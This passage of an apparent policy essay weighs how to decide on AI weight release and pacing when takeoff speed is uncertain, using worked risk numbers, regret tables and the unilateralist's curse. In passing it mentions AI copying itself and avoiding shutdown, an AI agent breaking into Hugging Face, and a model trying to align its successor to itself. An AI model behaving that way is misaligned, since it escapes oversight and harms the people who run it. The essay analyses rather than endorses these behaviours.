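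The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would, in expectation, narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5 percent.

Part of the reason is that the groups were waiting for different evidence. The worried group cared most about progress in alignment research, while the skeptics cared most about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. The groups also had very different timescales in mind, with the median worried participant expecting AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045 and the median skeptic by 2450. Their estimates for a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next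 thousand years were much closer, at 40 percent for the worried group and 30 percent for the skeptics.

This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that evidence will soon settle how dangerous AI is. But the study asked about total risk, and a policy's effect could be easier to settle. Suppose two people accept the invented numbers for open release, but one thinks a fast takeoff is 20 percent likely and the other 80 percent. The first expects release to lower risk by two points, and the second expects it to raise risk by four. If they learned how fast takeoff would be, they would agree about the effect of release. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask participants to separate disagreements about how likely a condition is from disagreements about what a policy does under it.

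Conditional forecasts could show how two risk factors interact. A forecaster would estimate the chance of catastrophe with and without release, in both a slow and a fast takeoff. Each person's four estimates imply how the two factors interact, and comparing forecasters would show whether they disagree about the interaction or only about how likely each takeoff speed is.

This has two serious problems. Only one of the four cases will ever happen, so at least three of the forecasts can never be scored. A conditional forecast also doesn't estimate cause and effect. Both of OpenAI's pauses followed alarming incidents, so a forecaster could reasonably think that catastrophe is more likely in a world where labs pause a lot, even if each pause makes the world safer. The question would have to specify that the decision to pause was random, or that everything before it was the same in every case.

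Forecasts about intermediate steps avoid some of these difficulties. Forecasters could ask, "If a leading lab announces a pause of at least a month, will any rival announce one within the next month?" That question could have an answer quite soon, and they could ask similar ones after each new pause. They would then build a track record on how labs respond to each other, though this would still fall far short of an estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

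### What a model can establish

A formal model can prove that a factor could reduce risk under some conditions and increase it under others. Armstrong and colleagues' model does this for the number of competitors and shows where the effect reverses. But we can't use the model to determine which side of that point the real AI race is on, and nobody has an obvious way to find out.

Changing an assumption can remove a reversal, as in Gan's model of equally able labs. How often a policy does best in a model is also easy to overinterpret, since in Commey's model this depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

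The experiment with online players shows how a model's threshold can become less distinct when real people are involved. In Domingos and Han's theoretical version of their game, the best strategy at a maximum risk of 60 percent is to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival, while at 90 percent it is to start with Safe and then copy. The players showed no clear change between the two risk levels. The model fits their behavior best when simulated players respond only weakly to payoffs and often switch strategy at random, which makes the threshold less sharp. Labs may be more calculating than online volunteers, but a sharp crossover in a model of perfectly rational developers could still be gradual in reality, or too small to notice.

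Models are most useful when they let researchers replace a question about catastrophe with one they can answer beforehand. In the work of Jensen and colleagues, whether cheap compute is dangerous depends on how much harder safety gets as performance rises, and labs could start to measure that on the AI systems they already have. Using Commey's model requires knowing how long different groups take to put a new capability to use. Hospitals and software maintainers could report how long they took after each open release. Criminals and spies won't report their times, so those estimates would have to come from investigations of actual attacks.

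## How should one choose when the sign of an effect is unknown?

A developer with a finished model must decide whether to publish the weights before research settles how open release interacts with takeoff speed. In the invented example of open release, publishing lowers the risk of catastrophe by four percentage points in a slow takeoff and raises it by six in a fast one. Even people who accept both numbers need a way to choose before they know which takeoff will happen.

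### The break-even probability

If p is the probability of a fast takeoff, release changes the average risk by

6p − 4(1 − p) = 10p − 4

percentage points. The change is zero at p = 0.4. More generally, if a policy lowers risk by a points under one condition and raises it by b points under another, the break-even probability of the harmful condition is a/(a + b). If release raised risk by 36 points in a fast takeoff instead of six, any chance of a fast takeoff above 10 percent would make it a bad bet.

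The developer doesn't have to know p exactly, only whether it is above or below 0.4. The formula also shows how much a mistake matters. Someone who publishes because a fast takeoff seems 30 percent likely, when the evidence supports 60 percent, raises average risk by two points. If the evidence supports 45 percent, publishing raises it by only half a point. A wrong choice therefore does the least harm on average when p is close to 0.4, which is also when the choice is hardest.

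### What information is worth

If the chance of a fast takeoff is 40 percent, risk averages 24 percent whether or not the developer releases the weights. A developer who knew the speed in advance would release them in a slow takeoff, where the risk would be 16 percent, and keep them private in a fast one, where it would be 30 percent. Average risk would then be 21.6 percent, or 2.4 percentage points lower. Decision analysts call this reduction the expected value of perfect information.

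Real evidence is less reliable. Suppose a forecast of takeoff speed is right 80 percent of the time, and the developer publishes only if the forecast is for a slow takeoff. There is a 48 percent chance that takeoff is slow and the forecast is right, in which case release lowers risk by four points. There is an 8 percent chance that takeoff is fast and the forecast is wrong, in which case release raises risk by six. The forecast is therefore worth 0.48 × 4 − 0.08 × 6 = 1.44 points. The table repeats the calculation for other starting probabilities:

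| Chance of a fast takeoff | Better choice without more information | Value of knowing the speed | Value of an 80 percent reliable forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Publish | 0.6 points | 0 |
| 20% | Publish | 1.2 points | 0.32 points |
| 40% | Either | 2.4 points | 1.44 points |
| 60% | Keep private | 1.6 points | 0.56 points |
| 80% | Keep private | 0.8 points | 0 |

Information is most useful at break-even, where the options are equally good in expectation. In the top row the forecast is useless, because even a forecast of a fast takeoff would raise the probability only from 10 to 31 percent, and the developer would still publish. Evidence can therefore greatly improve people's estimates about takeoff without helping them decide about release. A forecast this reliable can change the decision only if the starting probability is between about 14 and 73 percent.

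These values leave out the money and time needed to get the information. *Rationalising data collection for supporting decision making in building energy systems* (2024) subtracts the cost of a measurement from its benefit to determine whether it is worthwhile. In AI, the months spent waiting may matter most. The values also assume that people use the information well. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that people may misread a signal or give it the wrong weight. A lab that is eager to publish and would explain away any forecast of a fast takeoff gains nothing from a better forecast.

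### When the choice changes the odds

The example so far assumes that the developer's choice doesn't affect takeoff speed. With a 30 percent chance of a fast takeoff, release cuts risk from 23 to 22 percent. But publishing a strong model might speed up AI research. If it raises the chance of a fast takeoff from 30 to 40 percent, risk is 24 percent with release and 23 percent without, so the developer should keep the weights private. Release still lowers risk by four points in a slow takeoff, but it also makes a slow takeoff less likely.

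Publishing does more good than harm here unless it raises the chance of a fast takeoff by five percentage points or more. If it instead calmed the race enough to cut that chance to 20 percent, risk would also fall to 20 percent. A developer therefore needs two estimates of takeoff speed, one if it publishes and one if it doesn't, rather than a single forecast from outside experts.

### Choices that nobody can undo

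A developer that keeps its weights private can still publish them next year, but one that publishes today can't take them back. Suppose that a fast takeoff is 30 percent likely, that the takeoff's speed will become clear within a year, and that the developer's choice doesn't affect that speed. Risk is 23 percent if the developer never publishes, 22 percent if it publishes now, and 20.2 percent if it waits and publishes only in a slow takeoff. Publishing now is better than never publishing, but waiting lowers risk by a further 1.8 percentage points, which is the option value of waiting.

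Economists have found the same pattern in business investment. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) summarizes their work as showing that a firm should generally require more than a positive expected return before it makes an irreversible commitment.

Waiting a year may make the release less helpful to defenders. In the example, waiting is still the better choice if a late release in a slow takeoff lowers risk by more than about 1.4 points, just over a third of the original benefit. Otherwise, the developer should publish now.

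Waiting can also be irreversible. While the weights stay private, criminals may break into systems that defenders could have fixed, or the developer may gain so much power that nobody can check it later. Commey assigns open release a one-time loss of 0.38 or 0.52 units of welfare, depending on the safeguards, because nobody can recall the weights. The baseline assigns no such loss to controlled access, but the wider comparison allows for one of up to 0.65. Counting only the irreversibility of publishing biases the analysis toward waiting.

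Climate economists face a similar problem. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) includes an exercise in which a planner can cut emissions now or wait for a better estimate of how strongly the climate responds to them. Waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but it is better to act early if they learn slowly and a tipping point may come soon. A fast AI takeoff might be the worst case for waiting, since its speed may become clear only when it is nearly over.

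Delay does not always preserve an option. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites Adner and Levinthal, who say it does so only with a credible right to act later, a limit on losses in the meantime and a real decision at the end. A lab that postpones release "until things are clearer", without saying what evidence would count, may never make that decision. If thieves can steal the model's weights while the lab waits, its losses may have no clear limit.

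Some things cannot be learned by waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by waiting from learning by doing, which means developing or deploying a technology on a larger scale. Waiting delays the benefits, while learning by doing risks an irreversible commitment to a dangerous technology. In their model, a company knows at least as much as its regulator but cares less about harm to society or gains more from success. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale that the regulator adjusts as it learns.

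The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself. If a company stays below the cap even though it is more willing to take risks, it must see value in being able to stop later. Society has relatively more to lose, so it gains from this caution too. The regulator doesn't need to know what the company has learned.

But in this model there is only one company, and a higher level of a dangerous technology always does more harm. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover cases in which slowing down raises the risk, for instance by letting a less careful rival take the lead. Koh and Sanguanmoo also judge that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments now seems premature, because further scaling taught people a lot without causing significant harm. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before an AI agent broke into Hugging Face. Even if scaling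 had caused no significant harm, the decision to continue may still have been a bad gamble.

### Choosing without a probability

Some people doubt that anyone can meaningfully estimate the chance of a fast takeoff. Decision theorists call this deep uncertainty, and they have proposed rules that don't require a probability. The table adds a third hypothetical option, giving the weights only to selected defenders. An option's regret is how much more risk it carries than the best option for the takeoff that actually happens.

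| Option | Risk in a slow takeoff | Risk in a fast takeoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep private | 20% | 30% | 4 points |
| Publish | 16% | 36% | 6 points |
| Selected defenders only | 18% | 31% | 2 points |

The most cautious rule is to choose the option with the least bad worst case, which here means keeping the weights private. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods in climate economics, says this approach is often too conservative. A developer who followed the rule would keep the weights private even if the chance of a fast takeoff were one in a million.

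Under minimax regret, the developer chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. If the only options are publishing the weights and keeping them private, the developer again keeps them private. If giving them to selected defenders is also an option, the developer does that. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies the rule to climate policies across 100 different model structures, averaging over uncertain parameters within each structure and comparing regret between structures. The rule favored faster emissions cuts, so guarding against regret can call for more action as well as less.

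Minimax regret still does not account for how likely each case is. If a fast takeoff is only 10 percent likely, keeping the weights private means three percentage points more risk on average than publishing them, yet the rule selects it anyway. Adding an option that nobody should take can also reverse how the rule ranks the others. Suppose the simple choice between publishing the weights and keeping them private also includes publishing the weights with every training method, which has a risk of 12 percent in a slow takeoff and 45 percent in a fast one. The largest regret from keeping the weights private rises to eight points, because the new option has a much lower risk in a slow takeoff. Publishing the weights alone still has a largest regret of six points, so it becomes the recommended choice.

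*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes an alternative called robust decision making, which doesn't start from a best estimate of the future. Analysts stress-test strategies by computer against many plausible futures to see where each one fails, then try to improve it (Lempert, 2019, *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*). In the example, giving the weights to selected defenders is never more than two points worse than the best option. But if those defenders leaked the weights, risk in a fast takeoff might rise to 36 percent, and the option would be no better than publishing at either takeoff speed. An analyst who found this weakness would look for ways to prevent leaks before recommending the policy.

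*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) proposes robust decision making for AI companies' safety policies. It warns that under deep uncertainty, ordinary planning leads either to gridlock, because people can't agree on the assumptions, or to overconfidence in plans that fail when the future turns out differently. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025), Lempert hopes such methods can improve strained discussions among experts, officials and the public.

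Someone using this method must still choose which futures to test and how much failure is acceptable. The choice of futures strongly affected Commey's results. Counting how often each policy wins can also hide how small some wins are. Giving selected defenders first access was the best policy in 642 of Commey's 2,048 main cases, but in 118 of those it won by less than 0.01 units of welfare. In the baseline, open weights with safeguards came second, only 0.045 behind the best policy, while controlled access was 0.39 behind. A policy that is usually a close second may be a better choice than one that often wins but sometimes fails badly.

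Robust decision making is probably most useful for finding better options. If every remaining option fails badly under some conditions, the developer has to judge which failure is more likely, and that takes at least a rough probability. Expected value uses probabilities, but a calculation based on a made-up probability looks as precise as one based on good evidence. Of the three options, however, giving the weights to selected defenders has the lowest average risk whenever a fast takeoff is between 29 and 67 percent likely, so two people whose estimates differ within that range could both support it.

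### Betting on the world where one's action matters most

Sometimes it makes sense to plan for an unlikely world. Research on emergency shutdown, for example, might cut risk by three percentage points in a fast takeoff and do nothing in a slow one. Training inspectors might cut it by one point in a slow takeoff and do nothing in a fast one. The shutdown research does more good on average if a fast takeoff is more than 25 percent likely. A researcher can therefore work as if takeoff will be fast while thinking it probably won't be, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend.

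It can be hard to tell in which scenario an action matters most. A reader of one post asked whether its advice depends on how hopeful one is about alignment at each takeoff speed. If a fast takeoff is almost certain to end in disaster, extra research might do more in a scenario where the outcome is in doubt. The reply was that this possibility justifies only a modest adjustment, since nobody has robust arguments about how hard alignment is.

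Planning only for the case where an action has its largest effect becomes dangerous when the action helps in some cases and harms in others. Releasing a model's weights has its largest effect in a fast takeoff, so a developer who planned only for that case would keep them private. If a fast takeoff is 30 percent likely, keeping them private raises average risk from 22 to 23 percent. Someone who ignores a slow takeoff may waste some effort when choosing research topics, but may do net harm when deciding whether to release weights.

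A strategist can also easily bet on several assumptions at once. A plan that assumes a fast takeoff, hard alignment and a hostile rival, each independently 50 percent likely, is designed for a world with a one-in-eight chance of occurring. If the plan does harm in all other cases, its benefit in that world must be more than seven times the average harm in the others for it to do more good than harm on average. People who work on such a plan for years may also forget that its assumptions were a bet and begin to treat them as forecasts.

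### When new arguments keep reversing the answer

All these calculations assume that people have already found the arguments that matter. Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, compares the danger to that of a hiker who carefully refines a route and then notices that the compass needle has come loose. He calls an argument a crucial consideration if it would overturn a conclusion about where to direct one's efforts, and he describes how such arguments can alternate. His example is whether to fund nanotechnology:

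- Yes, because it could improve medicine, manufacturing and clean energy.
- No, because people could use it to make weapons of mass destruction.
- Yes, because someone will develop it anyway, and responsible people should get there first.
- No, because the responsible people are already ahead, and more money would only leave less time to prepare.
- Yes, because nobody will prepare seriously until a large project begins, and a project that begins earlier will take longer.
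- No, because superintelligence could remove the dangers of nanotechnology and so should come first.

Bostrom continues the sequence and sees no reason to think it ends. The argument for starting early is much like the later argument that reaching AGI soon would make takeoff slower.

One of his own tentative guesses has the same problem. He thought the leading AI project should ideally be many years ahead, so that it could slow down at the end and add safety measures. Other researchers have since argued that a long lead makes a coup easier and gives rival countries a reason to attack.

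Bostrom advises people to avoid hasty and irrevocable acts, look for missing arguments and improve society's ability to deliberate. He also suggests that a new argument should change expected values less than it first seems to warrant. For example, suppose release appears to lower risk by one point, but there is a 20 percent chance that an undiscovered argument would reverse the effect without changing its size. The expected benefit falls to 0.6 points, so release is still the better choice. It becomes the worse choice only if a reversal is more than 50 percent likely or the undiscovered harm would be much larger than the apparent benefit.

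Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* that it is reasonable to assume unknown harms and benefits cancel out only in some cases. One such case is helping an elderly person across the road, which slightly delays other people and so may change who meets whom and which children are born. These effects cancel in expectation, because refusing to help is just as likely to cause any particular one of them. They probably won't cancel in reality. If 100 independent effects each add or subtract one unit of value with equal probability, the total ends up about eight units from zero on average.

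Complex cluelessness arises when there are specific reasons to expect good effects, specific reasons to expect bad ones, and no clear way to weigh them. In Greaves's example, bed nets save children from malaria, but this also affects the size of the population, which might do more good or harm than the nets' direct effect. Open weights seem to be another example. The reasons to think they help defenders are quite different from the reasons to think they help attackers, so we can't assume that the benefits and harms cancel out.

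A person in this position might refuse to name one probability and say only that a fast takeoff is between 20 and 60 percent likely. Release then changes average risk by anything from −2 to +2 points. Greaves considers three rules for such cases:

- An option is permissible unless another is better at every probability in the range. The developer may then publish or not.
- An option is permissible only if no other is better at any probability in the range. Neither publishing nor keeping the weights private is then permissible.
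- If the probabilities in the range disagree about an option, there is no fact about whether it is permissible.

Greaves thinks the lack of any fact best captures the discomfort people feel in such cases, but that view doesn't help the developer choose. In *Maximal Cluelessness*, Mogensen combines the permissive rule with the premise that our actions have enormous and obscure indirect effects. He concludes that many priorities effective altruists have proposed are in tension with reasonable assumptions about how to act under uncertainty.

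A skeptic can reply, as Greaves acknowledges, that rational people should settle on a number. If the developer settles on 35 percent, release lowers average risk by half a point, so the developer should publish. The number is somewhat arbitrary, but so are the judgments people make when they take a job, have children or go to war, and few of them are unable to decide because of it. Greaves leaves open how serious the problem is.

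*The Train to Arbitraryland* makes a related objection to DiGiovanni, who argues that people understand the consequences of their actions too coarsely to say which would be best for the world overall. The essay points out that it is unclear how coarse understanding must be before a best guess can't be trusted. Whether release makes a catastrophe more likely in the next ten years is also a much narrower question than whether it is good for the world for all time. A person with a range of 20 to 60 percent doesn't need to reduce it to one number to decide, because evidence that moved the whole range to one side of 40 percent would be enough.

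### When several actors judge separately

A decision about open weights is rarely up to one developer. If several developers have similar models, any one of them can make that capability available to everyone by publishing its weights. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that such a group will act too often even if every member cares only about the common good.

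The unilateralist's curse is named after the winner's curse in auctions. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. Similarly, the developer most likely to publish is the one that most overestimates the benefits.

In the model, an action has a true value V, and each of N actors estimates it with an independent random error. Each actor goes ahead if its own estimate is positive. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the probability that at least one actor goes ahead is

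1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose release is harmful, with a true value of −1, and each developer's estimate of that value has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A developer that releases whenever its estimate is positive will do so by mistake 16 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one developer releases is 58 percent with five developers and 82 percent with ten. The chance would grow more slowly if developers tended to make the same mistakes, and wouldn't grow at all if their errors were identical.

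The same arithmetic predicts too little action when every actor has to agree. If a joint pause has a true value of +1 and needs the consent of five labs, all five will judge it worthwhile only 42 percent of the time. Separate judgments can therefore produce too many open releases and too few joint pauses, even when no one is selfish.

Actors can correct for this without communicating. A developer could ask what it would believe if it were the most optimistic of the group, since its decision to publish makes a difference only if the others hold back. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold when an action's true value is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An actor should go ahead only if its estimate of that value is above 0.54 when there are two actors, and above 1 when there are four.

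Sharing evidence or holding a vote can work better. In the example with five developers, a majority would wrongly favor release only 3 percent of the time. But it is hard to say who should vote. If only developers with a strong enough model can take part, the vote leaves out those who decided such a model was too dangerous to build, as well as the public, who would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe.

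History gives some reason to doubt this advice. Bostrom and colleagues concede that conforming to the group might not have made the past better, a point that *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* stresses. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse brought them closer to the right amount of it.

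Whether to defer to others may depend partly on what else pushes people to act or hold back. A lab that is behind its rivals may have commercial reasons to publish its model's weights, which add to the unilateralist's curse. An employee who exposes a danger risks being fired or sued, so there may already be too few such disclosures. The case for deferring is therefore much stronger for a lab that wants to publish a model than for an employee who wants to warn the public about one.

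## What policies have been designed to work under more than one condition?

A lab deciding whether to publish its weights has to guess how likely a fast takeoff is, but a well-designed policy can make that guess matter less. A government could write rules that take effect only when a model passes a stated test, choose measures that should help at any takeoff speed, or try to change the conditions, for instance by strengthening defenses until open release is safe even in a fast takeoff.

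### Thresholds in company policies

Most leading AI companies have published safety frameworks, which say what the company will do if a model becomes capable of something dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for smaller developers, starts with inexpensive tests of general capability. A developer whose model scores above a set threshold has to take stricter measures, including checks for particular hazards. This approach doesn't require the developer to predict when its models will become dangerous, as long as it notices when they do.

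Anthropic's change of position between August and November 2026 on its own acceleration threshold suggests that the hard part is noticing in time that a threshold has been crossed. If capability doubled every month, a company that recognized this three months late would by then have a model eight times as capable as the one that crossed the threshold.

Companies can also adjust their own rules to what rivals do. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* discusses a version of Anthropic's policy that let the company lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent protection. One more poorly protected model adds less risk if another is already in use, but if every company reserves this right, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. The paper argues that governments should enforce the rules instead of leaving this discretion to competing labs.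 It also notes that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the accompanying safety documentation it had committed to publish. After such cases, a lab has little reason to slow down in response to a rival's promise to do the same.

Governments haven't yet worked out how to define thresholds either. ARI (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly blocking releases of frontier models based on unspecified criteria. Labs can't prepare to meet criteria they don't know, and outsiders can't tell whether officials apply them fairly. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's proposed federal framework contains much more about overriding state laws than about how to define thresholds or measure whether a model has crossed them.

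### Tiers for open release

*Beyond the Binary* would let developers publish a model's weights only when there is credible evidence that people can manage the risks. Requiring this evidence before release makes sense because nobody can undo a release. The paper warns that without testing in advance, people may discover that a model crossed a dangerous threshold only after someone has misused it. Users can also accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by training it further, and standard tests often miss the change. The version a developer tests may therefore be safer than the versions people use.

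The paper also points out that developers have no common standard, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Because of this unilateralist's curse, tiers that only some developers adopt may have little effect.

Tiers based only on the danger an AI model poses also leave out much of what determines whether releasing it helps. In Commey's model, that depends on how soon adversaries would find a substitute and how much defenders need the AI model. The same AI model could therefore belong in a restricted tier this year and an open one next year. A regulator could review each AI model every few months, but could only move it toward openness.

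### Waiting before a model helps build the next

A waiting period can adapt to takeoff speed without anyone having to measure that speed. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called for slower capability growth so that risk prevention could keep up. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier. The law would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to improve future ones, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

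The AI Futures Project had already suggested a stricter version, in which labs could use only AI that finished training at least nine months earlier to help with AI research. The table shows how much more capable the newest AI would become than the AI that labs could use for research:

| Waiting period | Capability doubles every year | Capability doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.03 times | 1.4 times |
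| 60 to 90 days | 1.1 to 1.2 times | 4 to 8 times |
| Nine months | 1.7 times | 512 times |

The gaps in the last column wouldn't persist, because the rule would slow progress. But they show why a wait makes little difference in a slow takeoff and a large difference in a fast one. The AI Futures Project thinks people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself might accept such a rule for this reason.

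In its own experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) presents the difference between 14 days and the proposed 60 to 90 days as a sign of the pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, nearly as long as the gap between the two leading labs' public models in the fall.

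Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that the 14-day wait is hopelessly short. If six more generations of Claude would bring AI beyond Anthropic's power to stop, 14-day waits would add only 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. Both figures assume that nothing improves during a wait, although researchers could keep working with the older model. Häggström thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should stop whatever its rivals do. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would, which supports having a law but doesn't justify a lab doing nothing.

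Anthropic's rivals don't seem to be waiting. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, notes that a day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind attributed a leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement.

Even a wait required by law would need careful definitions. Amodei's version applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a lab might avoid it by making many small upgrades. Auditors would also have to decide which uses of a model count as improving the next one.

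The plan's other provisions are more like ordinary thresholds. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), companies would assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government or licensed testers could block training as well as release, and the law would hold back models whose safety and security hadn't kept up with their capabilities. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei has to assume competent operations and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. If alignment is much harder than that, even a perfectly enforced wait may only postpone disaster.

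### A limit on risk

The AI Futures Project would prefer to limit risk directly. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that each company causes an existential catastrophe, and the government might require each company to keep that chance below, for example, 1 percent a month. A company with good evidence of safety could move quickly, while one that caught its model trying to align a successor to itself would have to withdraw the model or find a fix. Unlike a fixed wait, the limit would respond to how hard alignment turns out to be.

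The 1 percent comes from the group's illustrative scenario of three companies and an 18-month takeoff. At full speed, a 75 percent total risk works out to about 2.5 percent a month for each company. If all three stay at exactly 1 percent a month, the total over 18 months is about 42 percent, close to the group's figure of 40 percent. If the rule lengthens takeoff by a year, to 30 months, the total rises to 60 percent, and the limit has to fall to about 0.6 percent a month to keep the total at 40 percent.

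The AI Futures Project calls its limit "enormously high" and compares it with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

The limit also depends on how accurate the assessors are. If their estimates are too low by a factor of 2.5, companies can race at full speed and still appear to comply. An error that large seems easy to make, since the worried and skeptical groups in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues gave estimates of existential risk from AI that differed by a factor of more than 150. Averaging several assessors' estimates, as the AI Futures Project suggests, helps only if they don't all make the same mistake.

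Assessors would also have to define the event whose probability they estimate. If they define AI takeover as more than a billion people dead, governments may lose the power to intervene long before it happens. An earlier sign, such as a chief executive being unable to turn off the company's data center, would be more useful, but the group admits that such signs are vague and hard to agree on. It also warns that a government could use subjective assessments to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder to do with a limit on compute.

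The group therefore suggests starting with simpler rules. A government could stop capability work immediately by making labs use all their compute to serve customers. While it prepared for risk assessments, it could then let training resume under a rule about how labs divide their compute or which models may help with AI research. To keep labs from passing off capability research as safety research, the government would make them publish the results and nearly all the code. A lab that cheated would then be paying for research that its rivals could also use. But labs might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them.

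All members of the group would start aggressive pacing once AI can fully automate coding. Their median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to start now. Waiting for the milestone risks starting too late, because by the time people agree that AI has reached it, AI may have passed more dangerous ones.

### Advice that survives opposite forecasts

In the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues described AI automating its own research and far surpassing people within a few years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published the same year, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead expected AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. A policy that both groups support is unlikely to depend much on takeoff speed.

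*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) lists what members of the two groups agree on. They want transparency and audits, governments that can track what AI companies are doing, and no AI in control of critical systems. They think AI's spread through the economy is generally good. They also agree that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one.

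Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, about whether to restrict access to the most capable models. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restrictions are hard to enforce and leave society dependent on a few companies, whose failures would then affect everyone. They would rather make society resilient to misuse. The AI Futures Project wants American labs to protect their models from theft and imitation, because slowing down achieves less if Chinese labs can copy the results.

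The group favors making all AI research public under an agreement between the United States and China, but thinks it less desirable for the United States to do so alone. The right policy on the spread of models seems to depend on both takeoff speed and international cooperation, so there may be no advice that works under all conditions.

A report from the think tank IFP recommends 23 measures that should all cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated AI research proves harmless. They include better defenses against cyberattacks and pandemics, and at least $84 million a year for the government's AI testing center. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) similarly recommends avoiding overregulation now while building the government's ability to regulate later.

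A measure that is useful if the danger is small can make things worse if the danger is large. Seven of IFP's measures are meant to extend the American lead over China, partly by supplying more electricity and building more data centers. These measures have obvious economic benefits if AI is safe. If it isn't, a longer lead could give China a reason to attack, and more compute could make developers less careful.

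Other measures are robust mainly because they do little. Suppose a reporting rule cuts risk from 20 to 19 percent in a slow takeoff and from 30 to 29 percent in a fast one. It does no harm in either case, but almost all the risk remains. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, finds that some proposals look great at first but fail when one traces their effects through a detailed scenario. Much of what the two groups agreed on would give governments information, and its value depends on whether anyone acts on that information. These limits are a good reason to combine robust measures with ones triggered by specific conditions.

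### Changing the conditions

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed in *My techno-optimism* (2023) speeding up technologies that favor defense over attack, such as those for cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines and more secure software. He calls this d/acc, short for defensive acceleration, though the "d" also stands for "decentralized" and "democratic".

Good enough defenses could remove a sign flip. In the invented example of open release, publishing the weights raises risk from 30 to 36 percent in a fast takeoff and lowers it in a slow one. If better defenses changed the fast-takeoff figures to 27 percent with private weights and 25 percent with open ones, release would lower risk at both speeds, and nobody would need to forecast takeoff speed to decide whether to publish. Defenses against pandemics would also be worth having even if AI never became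 dangerous.

Installing air filters in enough buildings could take years, so a fast takeoff might be over before the defenses were ready. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin suggested that the world prepare, as a fallback, to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment.

The July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier* addresses a different condition, whether rivals can trust each other to slow down. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies eventually signed it. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for a slowdown, but doesn't call for an immediate one. Such tools would help if labs or countries race only because they can't verify each other's restraint, but would help much less if one side wanted to race anyway.

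Of the letter's three claims, IFP found empirical support for rapid progress toward automated AI research, but thinks the case for serious danger, and for pacing as the response, rests more on qualitative arguments. It still recommends developing the tools, starting with shared test equipment and a data center whose activity outsiders can fully verify. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors inside companies would be enough for domestic rules, but that an international agreement would need stronger checks, such as devices that monitor network traffic, because governments are better able than companies to tamper with equipment.

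The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* imagines a full agreement to delay superintelligence worldwide until 2040. The delay would create a hardware overhang that could cause a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed, so the plan makes new data centers easy to destroy, for instance by giving each country's rival a kill switch for them. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no decision procedures. Inspectors might prove that both countries were complying with a limit without helping them agree on when to raise it.

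### The case against pacing

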